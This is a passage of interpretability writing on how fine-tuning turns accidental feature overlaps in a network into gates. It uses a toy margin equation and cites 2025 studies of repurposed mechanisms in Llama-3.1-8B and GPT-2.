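An accidental interaction can also become a useful one. Take the earlier example of accidental overlap, in which one unit responds to both the context and the cheese signal, and let k set the strength of its effect on the margin:

m = a − b − k · ReLU(0.5a + c − 2)

With a cheese drive of a = 3 and a context of c = 1, as before, the unit is active and the margin's sensitivity to the cheese drive is 1 − 0.5k. When k = 0.1, the sensitivity is 0.95 and the overlap hardly matters. If ignoring the cheese in this context earns more reward, training may raise k to 1.8, which lowers the sensitivity to 0.1. The unit gradually becomes a gate as k rises, and no particular value of k separates an accidental overlap from a gate.

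There is some evidence that training reuses existing parts in this way. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of base Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking when added to a version trained for reasoning, but not when added to the base model.

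*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 to choose between two names strengthened the components that already did this and added others that copied them, without creating a new kind of mechanism. This may not be typical, because *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) points out that GPT-2 was already about 98% accurate on that task, which left little for training to add.

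The matter-of-degree view is probably right about the way many mechanisms arise, so a measurement is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. In the example, an experimenter could copy the network when k is 0.1, then continue training one copy with conflicts and the other without. If k rises to 1.8 in the first copy and to 0.3 in the second, most of the increase comes from training on conflicts, even though the overlap began by accident.
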